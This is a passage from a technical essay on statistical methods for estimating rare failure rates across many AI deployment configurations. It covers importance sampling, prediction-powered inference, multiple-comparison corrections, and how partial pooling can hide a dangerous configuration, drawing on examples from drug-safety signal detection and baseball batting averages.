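- If the surrogate is right, and these cells fail 1% of the time while the others never fail, the evaluator expects 50 failures. The estimate is 50 × 0.4/10,000 = 0.2%, which is correct, with a relative error of about 14%. Testing all cells equally would give 20 failures and an error of about 22%.
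- If the surrogate is wrong, and all the failures are in the other cells at a rate of 0.25%, the evaluator expects 12.5 failures. The estimate is 12.5 × 1.6/10,000, again 0.2%, but the relative error rises to about 28%.

A bad surrogate therefore costs precision without biasing the result, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use a Gaussian process to choose q. After each batch of runs, they compute the probability of failure at every point and sample roughly in proportion to that probability times p(x). They draw a slowly declining share of the runs from p, so testing continues in regions that look safe. On one artificial problem, the five starting points missed three of the four failure regions, but the method found all four within 45 runs.

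Their hardest engineering example was a simulated shaft with a failure probability of 4.7 in a million. The method estimated this probability accurately in fewer than 100 runs, while direct testing would need over 200,000 runs on average to see a single failure. AI evaluators should not expect such a large reduction. Each shaft simulation returns a continuous measure of how close the shaft came to failing, so even passing runs help locate where failures occur, whereas a pass/fail test discards that information. The method also requires continuous inputs and scales poorly with their number. The shaft had five inputs, while the prompt embeddings in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* had 768 dimensions.

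Kim and colleagues use a grid of discrete settings, which is closer to a grid of deployment configurations. They first sample all settings equally, then shift over ten rounds towards the values that appear in failures, and weight the results by p/q. In the best case this gave the same precision with 156 times fewer runs, though most gains were less than tenfold. The shift can't begin until a failure turns up, and each round used between 500 and 100,000 samples.

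Both methods estimate the total failure probability over p. The same weighting can estimate the failure probability of a single configuration if the evaluator applies it within that configuration. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for one fixed query by sampling answers from a second model and reweighting them to match the model under test.

### Conformal correction of a Gaussian process

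Some methods use the Gaussian process's uncertainty to decide when to stop testing, so they can stop too early if its intervals are too narrow. Conformal prediction checks the intervals against real results. *AK-MCS-C²* (Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, 2026) leaves out each tested point in turn, predicts it from the others and divides the error by the predicted standard deviation. If nine in ten errors are within three predicted standard deviations, a 90% interval should extend about three standard deviations either side of the prediction, rather than the 1.64 that a normal distribution implies.

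The team compared stopping rules on a test function with many separate failure regions and a true failure probability of 7.30%. A classical rule stopped after a median of 409 runs with an estimate of 5.43%, which is 25.7% too low. The predicted uncertainty had become small even though entire failure regions were still undiscovered. Two conformal versions came within 0.6% of the true value after 525 and 541 runs. Another classical rule came within 0.7% after 564 runs, so conformal correction was not the only way to reduce the error.

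At a nominal level of 90%, the more cautious conformal version had coverage of 89% to 97% across four test problems. The other version's coverage fell to 74% on one problem, below the 80% that theory guarantees for it. The theory assumes that test points are exchangeable, and an algorithm that picks each point based on earlier results can break that assumption.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average across points. With 90% coverage on the grid, the intervals for 320 of the 3,200 cells can be wrong, and all 320 could belong to the one fine-tune that weakened the model's refusals. The procedure also compares predictions with known values, but a short pass/fail test of an AI model gives only a noisy estimate of a cell's failure rate.

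### Prediction-powered inference

A prediction can also replace expensive labels. Prediction-powered inference combines a cheap proxy score for every item with careful human labels for a few:

estimate = human average on labelled items + (proxy average on all items − proxy average on labelled items)

Suppose an automated grader marks 3% of 1,000 transcripts from one cell as failures. People then review 100 of those transcripts, chosen at random, and mark 2% as failures, while the grader marks 4% of the same 100. The corrected estimate of the cell's failure rate is 2% + 3% − 4% = 1%. If the grader is consistently too strict, the excess appears in both of its failure rates and cancels.

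*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) extends the method to many tasks with few labels each. The paper studies whether chatbots' answers to 186 questions about the 2024 US election changed when users mentioned their race or party. Each of 72 tasks compared one model's answers to two versions of the questions. GPT-5-mini rated how similar the answers were, and people rated 40 pairs per task, five times per pair, for a total of 14,400 human ratings.

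For each task, the team used the other 71 tasks to fit a curve that converts GPT-5-mini's ratings into expected human ratings, then corrected the result with the task's own labels. This gave narrower intervals than treating each task separately, but the team proved that using the other tasks this way helps only if the curve is nonlinear. A straight line adds nothing because a constant shift cancels out and the standard method already tunes the weight given to GPT-5-mini's ratings.

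When the experiment used another model's ratings as the truth, coverage fell below the nominal level if there were few labels. The main cause was tuning the proxy's weight on those same labels, and coverage improved when the weight was fixed at 1. The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. It applies to each task separately but requires labels from that task, so a cell with no runs, and therefore no labels, gets no interval.

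*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses a similar correction to estimate a new model's score on a large question bank. The method uses earlier models' results to predict the new model's answers and choose which questions to ask, then corrects the predictions with the real answers. Its intervals were as narrow as those from random sampling with up to five times as many questions. The guarantee holds even when the predictions are poor, but it applies only to the average over the bank. It is also approximate and requires a large number of questions. A simple interval that is valid at any sample size would be ±157 percentage points after 1,200 questions, which is wider than the entire 0 to 100% range of possible scores.

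### Pooling only to divide the budget

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, use a multilevel model to decide how many runs each task gets. Their target is the average success rate over a fixed benchmark of N tasks. If task i has success rate pᵢ and gets nᵢ runs, the variance of the average is

(1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ

For a fixed total number of runs, this is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), a rule called Neyman allocation. By this rule, a cell that fails 10% of the time should get nearly seven times as many runs as one that fails 0.2% of the time.

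The true rates are unknown, so the design has two stages. Every task first gets the same small number of pilot runs, and a beta-binomial model pools the results to estimate each task's variance. Without pooling, a task with no pilot failures would appear to have zero variance and get almost no further runs. The remaining budget is then allocated by the Neyman rule, with at least one new run per task. The final score is a weighted average of the raw pilot results and the raw new results, with weights chosen before testing.

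The pooled rates are not used to calculate the score, so errors in them waste runs but do not bias the estimate. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, the design reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% at 8 runs per task and 33.6% at 64, compared with giving every task the same number of runs. Perfect knowledge of the rates would have reduced it by about 60%. Pooling itself contributed little, since a version that analysed each task separately, with a prior tuned in hindsight, achieved reductions of 10.4% and 33.0%.

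On the grid, this design would need at least two runs in every cell, or 6,400 in total. Its guarantee would apply to the grid's average failure rate.

### Why a guarantee for the average does not cover an untested cell

If a cell has had no runs by the end of testing, the recorded results are the same whether its true failure rate is 0.2% or 100%. Every method would therefore give the cell the same interval in either case, and that interval would have to stretch from 0.2% to 100% to be right in both.

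If one untested cell failed on every run instead of none, the average over 3,200 cells would differ by only 0.03 percentage points. When an evaluator spreads 1,000 runs at random over the grid, any particular cell has a 73% chance of getting none. The margin of error for the average can account for untested cells because each cell had a known chance of being tested. A Gaussian process or a multilevel model can give the untested cell an interval narrower than 0% to 100% only because its kernel or population distribution made a rate of 100% very unlikely before any runs.

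## Many cells at once: does pooling remove the multiple-comparisons problem?

Suppose every cell in the 3,200-cell grid has a true failure rate of exactly 0.2%, and an evaluator runs each one 50 times. The chance that a particular cell shows two or more failures is

1 − 0.998^50 − 50 × 0.002 × 0.998^49 ≈ 0.46%

so about 15 cells will do so by luck. Their raw failure rates will be at least 4%, twenty times the true rate. Two failures in 50 runs would be good evidence of a problem if the evaluator had tested only one cell, but not when chance alone produces 15 such cells. This is the multiple-comparisons problem, and partial pooling deals with it differently from the standard corrections.

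### Raising the threshold or moving the estimate

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false alarm in the grid below 5%, each cell is allowed a risk of 0.05/3,200, or about 0.0016%. At a true rate of 0.2%, the chance of three or more failures in 50 runs is 0.015%, which is too high. The chance of four or more is 0.0003%, so an alarm requires four failures, a raw rate of 8%. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but also many real ones. A cell with a true rate of 4% has a 60% chance of showing at least two failures but only a 14% chance of at least four.

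The same correction widens confidence intervals. After 50 clean runs, the upper bound on a single cell's failure rate is 5.8%. For 3,200 such bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each has to rise to 19.9%.

Whether the correction is cautious depends on what the evaluator has to prove. If a configuration stays in use until someone proves it dangerous, testing more cells makes it harder to withdraw any of them, an objection that *Discussion of “Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Trial Safety Issues”* (2012) raises for drugs. If a configuration needs proof of safety before release, testing more cells makes approval harder.

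A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, in effect compares the number of cells that reach a threshold with the number expected to reach it by chance. In the example, we would expect 0.47 cells to reach three or more failures by chance. If ten cells do, less than 5% of them would be due to chance, and the procedure flags all ten. If only three cells do, each with exactly three failures, it flags none.

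Partial pooling changes the estimates themselves. With a Beta(1, 499) prior, the estimated failure rate for a cell with two failures in 50 runs falls from 4% to 0.55%. If the cells looked even more alike across the 160,000 runs, giving a prior sample size of 5,000, the estimate would be 0.24%. The evaluator would then have little reason to single out any of the 15 unlucky cells.

### The case for dropping corrections

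Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) argue in *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that a multilevel model usually makes a separate correction unnecessary. They also reject the corrections' aim of limiting classical false positives, which are claims of a difference where the true difference is exactly zero. They think exact zeros are rare outside fields such as genetics. They worry instead about errors of sign (claiming that A is worse than B when B is worse) and errors of magnitude (calling a small effect large, or a large one negligible).

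Their algebra shows why pooling helps. Let z be the difference between two cells' raw results, divided by its standard error. If σ² is the noise variance of each cell's result and τ² is the variance of the true values, the same ratio after pooling is

pooled z = z / √(1 + σ²/τ²)

Pooling pulls the two estimates together more than it narrows their intervals, so fewer differences look convincing. For Beta(1, 499) with 50 runs per cell, σ² is about ten times τ², and the formula reduces z to 30% of its raw value, so a difference of three standard errors becomes 0.9. The formula assumes normally distributed results, so it is only a rough guide for rare failures. If τ² were ten times σ², z would keep 95% of its value. The correction therefore depends on how much the cells seem to differ, unlike Bonferroni, which depends only on the number of cells.

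To test this, Gelman and his co-authors ran 1,000 simulations based on the eight-school coaching study. In each one, they drew true effects for the schools from a normal distribution, added noise, and checked all 28 pairs for significant differences.

| Standard deviation of true effects | Analysis | Pairs called different | Share of those with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Each school separately | 7% | 63% |
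| 5 points | Multilevel | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Each school separately | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Multilevel | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller spread, the separate analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, while the multilevel model found one in 5%. The multilevel model used no extra information, since its priors on the mean and the spread were flat.

Pooling can also be less strict than a multiple-comparisons correction. For average maths scores in US states in 2007, a hierarchical model identified more differences between states than a false-discovery-rate correction did. The states really do differ, so the model shrank their averages very little.

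These results support the argument when the population model is right, as it was in the simulations, where both the true effects and the fitted model were normal. With the larger spread, however, the multilevel model correctly identified only about 3 differences per 100 pairs, while the separate analysis identified about 10. Gelman and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for reliability, but in a safety test, a missed difference could mean that shrinkage has hidden a dangerous cell.

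The developers of HiBayES, a software package for multilevel analysis of AI evaluations, also state that no correction for multiple comparisons is needed. But the argument applies only if the model fits the structure of the grid. Gelman and colleagues warn against treating 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and race as 120 exchangeable groups, and a grid of prompts, tools and fine-tunes has the same kind of structure.

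### Where pooling fails to control false alarms

Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested the claim by simulating the kind of uneven data that ecologists collect. Each dataset had 5, 10 or 20 groups, and the maximum number of measurements per group ranged from 3 to 1,000 across scenarios. The standard deviation between groups was a tenth of, equal to, or ten times the standard deviation within them. Some datasets were balanced, and in others some groups had far fewer measurements than the rest. The team ran 2,016 scenarios 100 times each.

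Every dataset was built with some pairs of groups exactly equal, so any reported difference between them was a false alarm. With pooling, the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm among these pairs, was above 5% in about 73% of the scenarios. Pooling never raised this rate and often made it much lower, but it did not guarantee that the rate stayed within the promised 5%.

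The outcome depended mostly on how strongly the model pooled. The team measured this with an index:

pooling index = (p_none − p_multi) / (p_none − p_complete)

Each p is an effective number of parameters, roughly the number of values the model can adjust freely. With 20 groups, a model without pooling has about 20 and a completely pooled model has one. If the multilevel model behaves as if it had six, the index is 14/19, or 0.74.

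False alarms became more common as the index fell, as the number of groups rose, and when the data were even slightly unbalanced. An index of 0.65 or more usually kept the family-wise error rate below 5%, at least for normal data and up to 20 groups. Four analyses of real data had indices between 0.11 and 0.61. One, which compared 49 plant species on four parameters (4,704 comparisons), had a high family-wise error rate.

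The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ogle and colleagues count false alarms between exactly equal groups, but Gelman and colleagues consider such groups unrealistic. If the other groups differ widely, the model estimates a large variance between groups and hardly pulls the equal groups' estimates together. Each equal pair then has nearly a 5% chance of a false alarm, and eight independent pairs would have a 34% chance of at least one.

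Two configurations in an AI grid can plausibly have exactly the same failure rate, for example if they differ only in a tool the model never calls. The grid also has 5.1 million pairs of cells, and some cells will probably be tested far more than others. Strong pooling should still protect the rarely tested cells from false alarms, but it does little for cells with thousands of runs. An evaluator who has to keep false alarms below a fixed rate should therefore simulate the whole procedure on grids with known failure rates and count the false alarms.

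### Picking the worst-looking cell

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a cell chosen before testing but can fail badly for one chosen because of its results. If true rates follow Beta(1, 499) and each of the 3,200 cells gets 50 runs, about 24 cells will show exactly two failures. The standard exact interval for two failures in 50 runs is 0.5% to 13.7%, but only about half of those 24 cells have true rates inside it. The rest have lower rates and, by chance, failed more often than expected.

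The pooled posterior doesn't have this problem. For these cells it is Beta(3, 547), and its 95% credible interval contains the true rate for 95% of them. The posterior is already conditioned on all the results, and the results determine which cells look worst, so knowing that the evaluator picked a cell for its results adds no information.

This reasoning holds only if the assumed distribution of failure rates across cells is correct. Suppose instead that 99% of cells fail 0.2% of the time and the other 1%, or 32 cells, fail 4% of the time. A beta distribution with the same mean and spread is roughly Beta(0.39, 165). Under that distribution, a cell with two failures has an estimated failure rate of 1.1% and a 0.3% chance of a true rate of 4% or more. But about nine of the roughly 23 cells with exactly two failures have a true rate of 4%. The beta distribution matches the mean and spread but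 has the wrong shape at high rates, and an evaluator who picks the worst-looking cells relies on it where that error is largest.

### Is this cell bad, which is worst, and is any above the limit?

The evaluator can decide whether a particular cell is bad from that cell's posterior alone, using the probability that its failure rate is above some limit. If the evaluator flags every cell for which this probability is at least 95%, no more than 5% of the flagged cells should be false alarms on average, provided the model is right.

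Finding the worst cell requires comparing all the posteriors. Software for Bayesian models usually produces draws, each containing one plausible rate for every cell. The probability that a cell is the worst is the share of draws in which it has the highest rate. Gelman and colleagues compared US states this way, using 1,000 draws.

The highest pooled estimate is a poor guide to the highest true rate. Suppose true failure rates follow a Beta(1, 499) distribution across 3,200 cells, each tested with 50 runs. The cell with the highest estimate usually has three failures and an estimate of 0.73%, while the highest true rate is typically about 1.7%. A cell with that true rate has a 42% chance of passing all 50 runs.

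Before a release, the evaluator may care most about whether any cell exceeds the limit. Under Beta(1, 499), a single untested cell has a one in 24,000 chance of failing more than 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 3,200 untested cells does so is 12.5%. Fifty clean runs in every cell would reduce that chance only to 4.8%.

That calculation treats the cells as independent, which is correct only if the population is known. If Beta(0.1, 49.9) fits the evidence equally well, the chance for a single untested cell rises to about one in 80, as in the earlier full Bayesian example. If the evaluator treated 3,200 such cells as independent, it would seem practically certain that at least one exceeds the limit. The correct probability is about 56%, the average of 12.5% under the first population and nearly 100% under the second.

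The cells depend on one another because they share a population, and in a logistic model they also share terms, such as the effect of a fine-tune. If one fine-tune is worse than expected, all 640 of its cells are worse together. The individual posteriors omit this dependence, so the evaluator needs the joint posterior of all the rates to estimate the probability that at least one is above the limit. The estimate is the share of posterior draws in which the highest rate is above the limit. Without the draws, the evaluator knows only that this probability lies between the largest of the individual probabilities and their sum.

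*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a related test from classical statistics. The analyst simulates data in which no drug has an unusual link with any side effect, records the strongest apparent link in each simulation, and compares the real data with these results. For the grid, an evaluator would simulate 3,200 cells that all fail 0.2% of the time. The highest count in any cell would reach four failures in only about 1% of simulations, so a real cell with four failures would be evidence that the cells do not all have the same failure rate. Unlike the joint posterior, this test does not give the probability that some cell's failure rate is above a chosen limit.

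### The gamma-Poisson shrinker in drug safety

Drug regulators have used partial pooling on a similar problem for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and analysts arrange the reports in a table with a row for each type of event and a column for each drug. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (DuMouchel, 1999) describes such tables as having millions of cells, most with a count of zero or one. DuMouchel's method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, is designed to find cells with unusually high counts.

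For each cell, analysts first calculate an expected count:

E = (all reports of the event × all reports about the drug) / all reports

The observed count N then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE, where λ is the reporting ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the event turns up with this drug as often as with drugs in general. If the population of ratios is a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, the pooled estimate is

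estimate of λ = (N + α) / (E + β)

Tan and colleagues give the example of a single report where the expected count was 0.01, so the raw ratio is 100. With α and β both 0.5, the estimate is 1.5/0.51, or 2.94.

For rare failures, this is practically the beta-binomial model in different units. At an average failure rate of 0.2%, a cell with 50 runs has an expected count of 0.1. Beta(1, 499) corresponds to α = β = 1, so two failures give a ratio of 3/1.1 = 2.73. Multiplying that ratio by 0.2% gives 0.55% again.

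DuMouchel's full model uses a mixture of two gamma distributions, one for the many pairs with ratios near 1 and one for the few with high ratios. The results determine how much weight each distribution gets for a given pair, so the model can shrink the ratio for a pair with a very high count towards the high group instead of towards 1.

Two groups may still be too few. *pvEBayes* (2025), a guide to software for these methods, fitted the shrinker to reports about statins, a class of cholesterol drugs. The shrinker flagged much the same pairs as a more flexible model, but its intervals for the ratios were very wide and its posterior distributions stayed near 11. A model can therefore be good enough to flag cells but poor at estimating how bad they are.

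According to *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025), analysts commonly flag a pair if the fifth percentile of the posterior for λ is above 2, meaning that the model gives at least a 95% probability that the ratio is more than twice the normal level. This table compares this alarm rule with others on the grid, using the Beta(1, 499) population and 50 runs per cell.

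| Alarm rule | Failures needed in 50 runs | False alarms if all 3,200 cells fail 0.2% of the time | Chance of flagging a 4% cell | Chance of flagging a 10% cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test, no correction | 2 | 15 | 60% | 97% |
| Pooled, fifth percentile above 0.8 | 3 | 0.5 | 32% | 89% |
| Bonferroni | 4 | 0.01 | 14% | 75% |
| Pooled, fifth percentile above 2 | 5 | 0.0002 | 5% | 57% |

With this population, the usual drug-safety rule is stricter than Bonferroni and would miss 19 out of 20 cells that fail at twenty times the average rate. Because every cell has the same number of runs, each rule amounts to a minimum number of failures, and pooling can't change how the cells rank. Pooling does change the ranking when the numbers of runs differ. One failure in five runs has a higher raw rate than five failures in 100 runs (20% versus 5%) but a lower pooled estimate (0.40% versus 1.0%).

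### Missed and late signals

The FDA, the US drug regulator, routinely applies a version of the shrinker to a database of more than seven million drug reports. In its plots, a pair with one report and a raw ratio of 10,000 gets a score close to 1. A pair with two reports needs a ratio of about 10,000 to score above 5, while a pair with 20 reports needs a ratio of only about 10. The method has found real problems. The first vaccine safety signal it detected on its own was fever-related seizures in young children after a 2010–11 flu vaccine.

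Direct comparisons with unshrunk ratios are less favourable to shrinkage. Over one seven-month period, 136 drug-event pairs led to safety changes in drug labels. At the usual thresholds, an unshrunk ratio flagged 77 of them and the shrinker flagged 40. The unshrunk ratio also flagged all 40 of those, usually earlier than the shrinker did. Another unshrunk ratio flagged all ten confirmed pairs involving drugs that were later withdrawn from the market, on average ten quarters before withdrawal. The shrinker flagged seven of the ten, on average 4.7 quarters before withdrawal. *Safety signals of perfluorohexyloctane ophthalmic solution in patients with dry eye disease* also lists late detection as a drawback of Bayesian methods.

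These comparisons don't isolate the effect of shrinkage, because the rules also had different thresholds. An unshrunk ratio with a low threshold flags more real signals but also more false alarms. For vaccine reports, *Signal detection on spontaneous reports of adverse events following immunisation* found that the best-ranked version of the shrinkage method used a threshold of 0.8 instead of 2. Lowering the threshold may therefore recover some of the missed signals. In the grid, it would raise the chance of flagging a 4% cell from 5% to 32%.

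Explicit corrections can also compete with pooling. *Evaluation of statistical methods for safety signal detection* compared eight methods in simulations, including a Bayesian hierarchical model. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and a newer false-discovery-rate method gave the best overall balance between finding real signals and avoiding false ones. Tan and colleagues point out that one widely used Bayesian method ignores how the ratios vary jointly and may therefore fail to control the false discovery rate.

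Researchers still disagree about how many false alarms to accept. *Pharmacovigilance analysis of iodinated contrast media related respiratory adverse effects* counts a signal only if four methods, including the shrinker, all flag it, and acknowledges that this may miss some signals. *Real-world safety of Symdeko* uses the same four methods but counts a signal if any one flags it.

The right threshold depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm. The EMA, the European drug regulator, lists a study in which an unshrunk rule flagged 217 drug problems an average of 2.45 years earlier. Reviewers had to assess 1,561 alarms to get those early warnings, or 7.2 per warning. Checking an alarm may require reviewing medical records and other data, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug without harm.

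AI evaluators can check an alarm by running the cell again. In the example, they could flag every cell with two or more failures and give each one 1,000 new runs. A cell with a true rate of 4% would then have about 40 failures, and a cell at 0.2% about two. The new runs weren't used to choose the cells, so the selection problem doesn't affect them. Rerunning the 15 false alarms would take 15,000 runs, less than a tenth of the 160,000 already done. The evaluators would still miss the 40% of 4% cells that have fewer than two failures in their first 50 runs.

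## When shrinkage hides a bad configuration: theory and simulation

Suppose one cell in the grid fails 5% of the time, while the other 3,199 follow the Beta(1, 499) population, whose average failure rate is 0.2%. An evaluator runs each cell 50 times. The bad cell has a 7.7% chance (0.95^50) of passing every run, and its pooled estimate is then 1/550, or 0.18%. Its most likely result is two failures, for an estimate of 0.55%. Over many repetitions, its estimates would average 0.64%, about an eighth of the true rate. To get an estimate of 5%, the cell would have to fail about 27 of 50 runs.

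### Lower total error, but not for every cell

A pooled estimate barely changes from one test to the next. That makes it accurate for ordinary cells, but for the bad cell it is consistently about 4.4 percentage points too low. The raw rate is right on average but varies a lot. The table compares their typical errors, measured as root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
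|---|---|---|
| Typical error for an ordinary cell | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Typical error for the 5% cell | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Sum of squared errors over the grid | 1,284 | 135 |

Pooling cuts the total squared error across the grid by 89%, but it doubles the squared error for the one dangerous cell. With this population and 50 runs per cell, the raw rate is a better estimate than the pooled one for any cell whose true failure rate is above about 2.7%. Only about one cell in a million has a rate that high under Beta(1, 499), so the extra error in those cells barely affects the average that pooling minimises.

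*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) contains the best-known demonstration of shrinkage, which predicts 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the season from their averages after 45 at-bats. The shrinkage formula, the James-Stein estimator, moved every player's average 79% of the way towards the group's mean, on a scale that gives all players about the same noise. This reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

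One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. His early average was 0.400, the formula predicted 0.290, and he hit 0.346 for the rest of the season. The error for a single player can be much larger than that. With k players, shrinkage can make one player's expected squared error up to about k/4 times that of the raw average. With 3,200 cells, that factor would be about 800. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022), a paper on related estimators, adds that such exceptional cases reduce the overall benefit of shrinkage.

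### The tyranny of the majority

Whether this trade is acceptable depends on the decision. A provider that wants to know how its whole grid performs can accept a large error in one cell, but a customer who uses only that cell can't. *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro, 2026) distinguishes these aims as aggregate and individual accuracy, and uses the phrase "tyranny of the majority" for the harm shrinkage does to unusual individuals.

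Their argument concerns the weight that an estimate gives to a unit's own data. For unit i, the best weight is

wᵢ = λᵢ² / (λᵢ² + σ²/T)

where λᵢ² is the variance of the distribution from which the unit's true value comes, and σ²/T is the noise variance of its average after T observations. The James-Stein estimator replaces λᵢ² with a single value estimated from all units, so the majority determines everyone's weight. The resulting error is the difference between the two weights, multiplied by the unit's distance from the mean. It is therefore largest for outliers.

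In the running example, the noise variance is ten times the variance between cells, so every cell's own data get a weight of 9%. Suppose the bad cell comes from an experimental family of configurations whose failure rates vary more, with a variance equal to the noise variance. Its own data should then get a weight of 50%. If it fails twice in 50 runs, its raw rate is 3.8 points above the population mean, and the common 9% weight makes its estimate about 1.6 points lower than the 50% weight would.

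Giacomini and colleagues instead calculate each unit's weight from its own history. The weight increases when the unit's results are far from the common mean relative to their noise. In simulations with 10,000 draws, the James-Stein estimator had lower average error when true effects followed a normal distribution. Individual weights did better when the distribution had heavy tails, so that extreme values were more common.

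They also reanalysed data on 72 firms from an experiment that sent fictitious job applications to large US employers. Individual weights classified 4.3% of firms as favouring men by more than five percentage points in reply rate, compared with 1.4% for an empirical Bayes method. The individual weights also predicted later rounds of the experiment slightly better, with average squared error about 6% lower.

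This remedy doesn't suit pass/fail results when failures are rare. If a cell passes all 50 runs, its results don't vary, so the formula estimates its noise as zero and gives its own data a weight of 100%. The cell's estimated failure rate then falls from 0.18% to zero, even further from 5%.

### Limited translation

Efron and Morris proposed a simpler protection called limited translation, which uses the shrinkage estimate but limits how far it can move from the unit's raw result. In the baseball data, one version capped the movement at 0.68 standard deviations, which raised Clemente's prediction from 0.290 to 0.351, close to his actual 0.346. In theory, this cap reduces the largest possible expected squared error for one player from 4.6 to 1.5 times that of the raw average, while keeping 80% of shrinkage's reduction in total squared error.

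The limit also keeps estimates closer to results caused by bad luck. Thurman Munson started the season at 0.178 and then hit 0.316. Full shrinkage predicted 0.244 for him, and limited translation predicted 0.218. His error was the largest under every method, so in this example the limit made the worst error bigger.

Applying the same limit on the same scale to the grid would raise the estimate for a cell with two failures in 50 runs from 0.55% to about 2.3%, which is much closer to the true rate of the 5% cell. But about 24 ordinary cells would also have two failures by chance, and they would get the same 2.3% estimate although their true rates average 0.55%. The limit would not change the pooled estimate of 0.18% for a clean cell, because that estimate is already within 0.68 standard deviations of zero.

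### A population with room for outliers

Limited translation overrides the population model. An alternative is to change the model so that it expects some bad cells. Suppose 98% of cells come from Beta(1, 499), and 2% are outliers from Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. An outlier has an 11.3% chance of exactly two failures in 50 runs, and an ordinary cell has a 0.74% chance. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a cell with two failures is an outlier:

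0.02 × 0.113 / (0.02 × 0.113 + 0.98 × 0.0074) ≈ 24%

Each component also gives its own estimate of the failure rate, 3/60 for an outlier and 3/550 for an ordinary cell. The mixture averages them:

0.24 × 5% + 0.76 × 0.55% ≈ 1.6%

The table repeats this calculation for other results and shows how likely each one is for the 5% cell.

| Failures in 50 runs | Chance for the 5% cell | Estimate with Beta(1, 499) | Probability that the cell is an outlier | Estimate with the mixture |
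|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 0.18% | 0.3% | 0.19% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.36% | 3% | 0.46% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.55% | 24% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 22% | 0.73% | 75% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.91% | 97% | 8.1% |

With three failures, the mixture gives nearly the right answer, whereas the single beta distribution gave 0.73%. With no failures, the two estimates are almost identical. An outlier has a 15% chance of passing all 50 runs and an ordinary cell has a 91% chance, so a clean result lowers the probability that the cell is an outlier from 2% to 0.3%. A better prior can correct the estimate for a bad cell that has failed a few times, but not for one that has passed every run, because its results are the same as those of thousands of good cells.

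The mixture does give a more realistic picture of the clean cells as a group. About ten of the grid's 64 or so outliers would be among the roughly 2,860 clean cells. Under Beta(1, 499), the chance that a clean cell fails more than 2% of the time is about one in 66,000. Under the mixture it is about one in 950, so we would expect three such cells in the grid. An evaluator who reports only the average estimate for each cell would miss this difference. Finding those cells takes more runs. For a cell that fails 5% of the time, 90 runs would reduce the chance of a clean record to 1%.

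The assumed share of outliers also affects the estimates. If it is 0.2% instead of 2%, a cell with two failures has only a 3% chance of being an outlier, and its estimate falls from 1.6% to 0.68%. Assuming too high a share causes false alarms. In a grid with no outliers, about two cells would have three failures by chance, and the original mixture would estimate their failure rates at 5.2%.

With enough data, an analyst can estimate the share. Chakraborty, Datta and Mandal (2018), in *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model*, did this for poverty rates in 3,141 US counties. They predicted each county's rate from food-stamp use, then modelled the departures from those predictions with a narrow distribution for most counties and a wide one for the rest. They estimated that about 7% of counties belonged to the wide distribution, and 40 counties had a probability above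 90% of belonging to it.

Chakraborty and colleagues were mainly worried that outliers would cause too little shrinkage, rather than that shrinkage would hide them. When a model has only one normal distribution, a few extreme units can inflate its estimated spread so much that it hardly shrinks anything. The grid has the same problem. A single beta distribution with the same mean and spread as the mixture has a prior sample size of only about 10. It would give an ordinary cell with one failure an estimate of 1.7%, nearly four times the mixture's 0.46%, and a clean cell an estimate of 0.07%. A bad cell with few runs is an outlier with very noisy data, and Chakraborty and colleagues note that no satisfactory solution exists for that case.

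### Heavy tails and the horseshoe

Like a mixture, a heavy-tailed population makes extreme failure rates more plausible, but it doesn't divide cells into two groups. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) compares several populations on the baseball data. With a normal population, the model moves every result toward the mean by the same fraction of its distance from it, so the most exceptional player's result moves furthest. A wider normal distribution would reduce the shrinkage for everyone, including players who aren't exceptional.

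With a double-exponential population, which has heavier tails, the movement stops growing beyond a certain distance, much as in limited translation. With a Cauchy population, which has still heavier tails, the movement approaches zero for very extreme results. The predictions for Clemente were 0.290 with the normal population, 0.304 with the double exponential and 0.314 with the Cauchy. The Cauchy version also reduced the mean squared error over all 18 players by 5%, so in this example moving Clemente's prediction less didn't make the other predictions worse overall.

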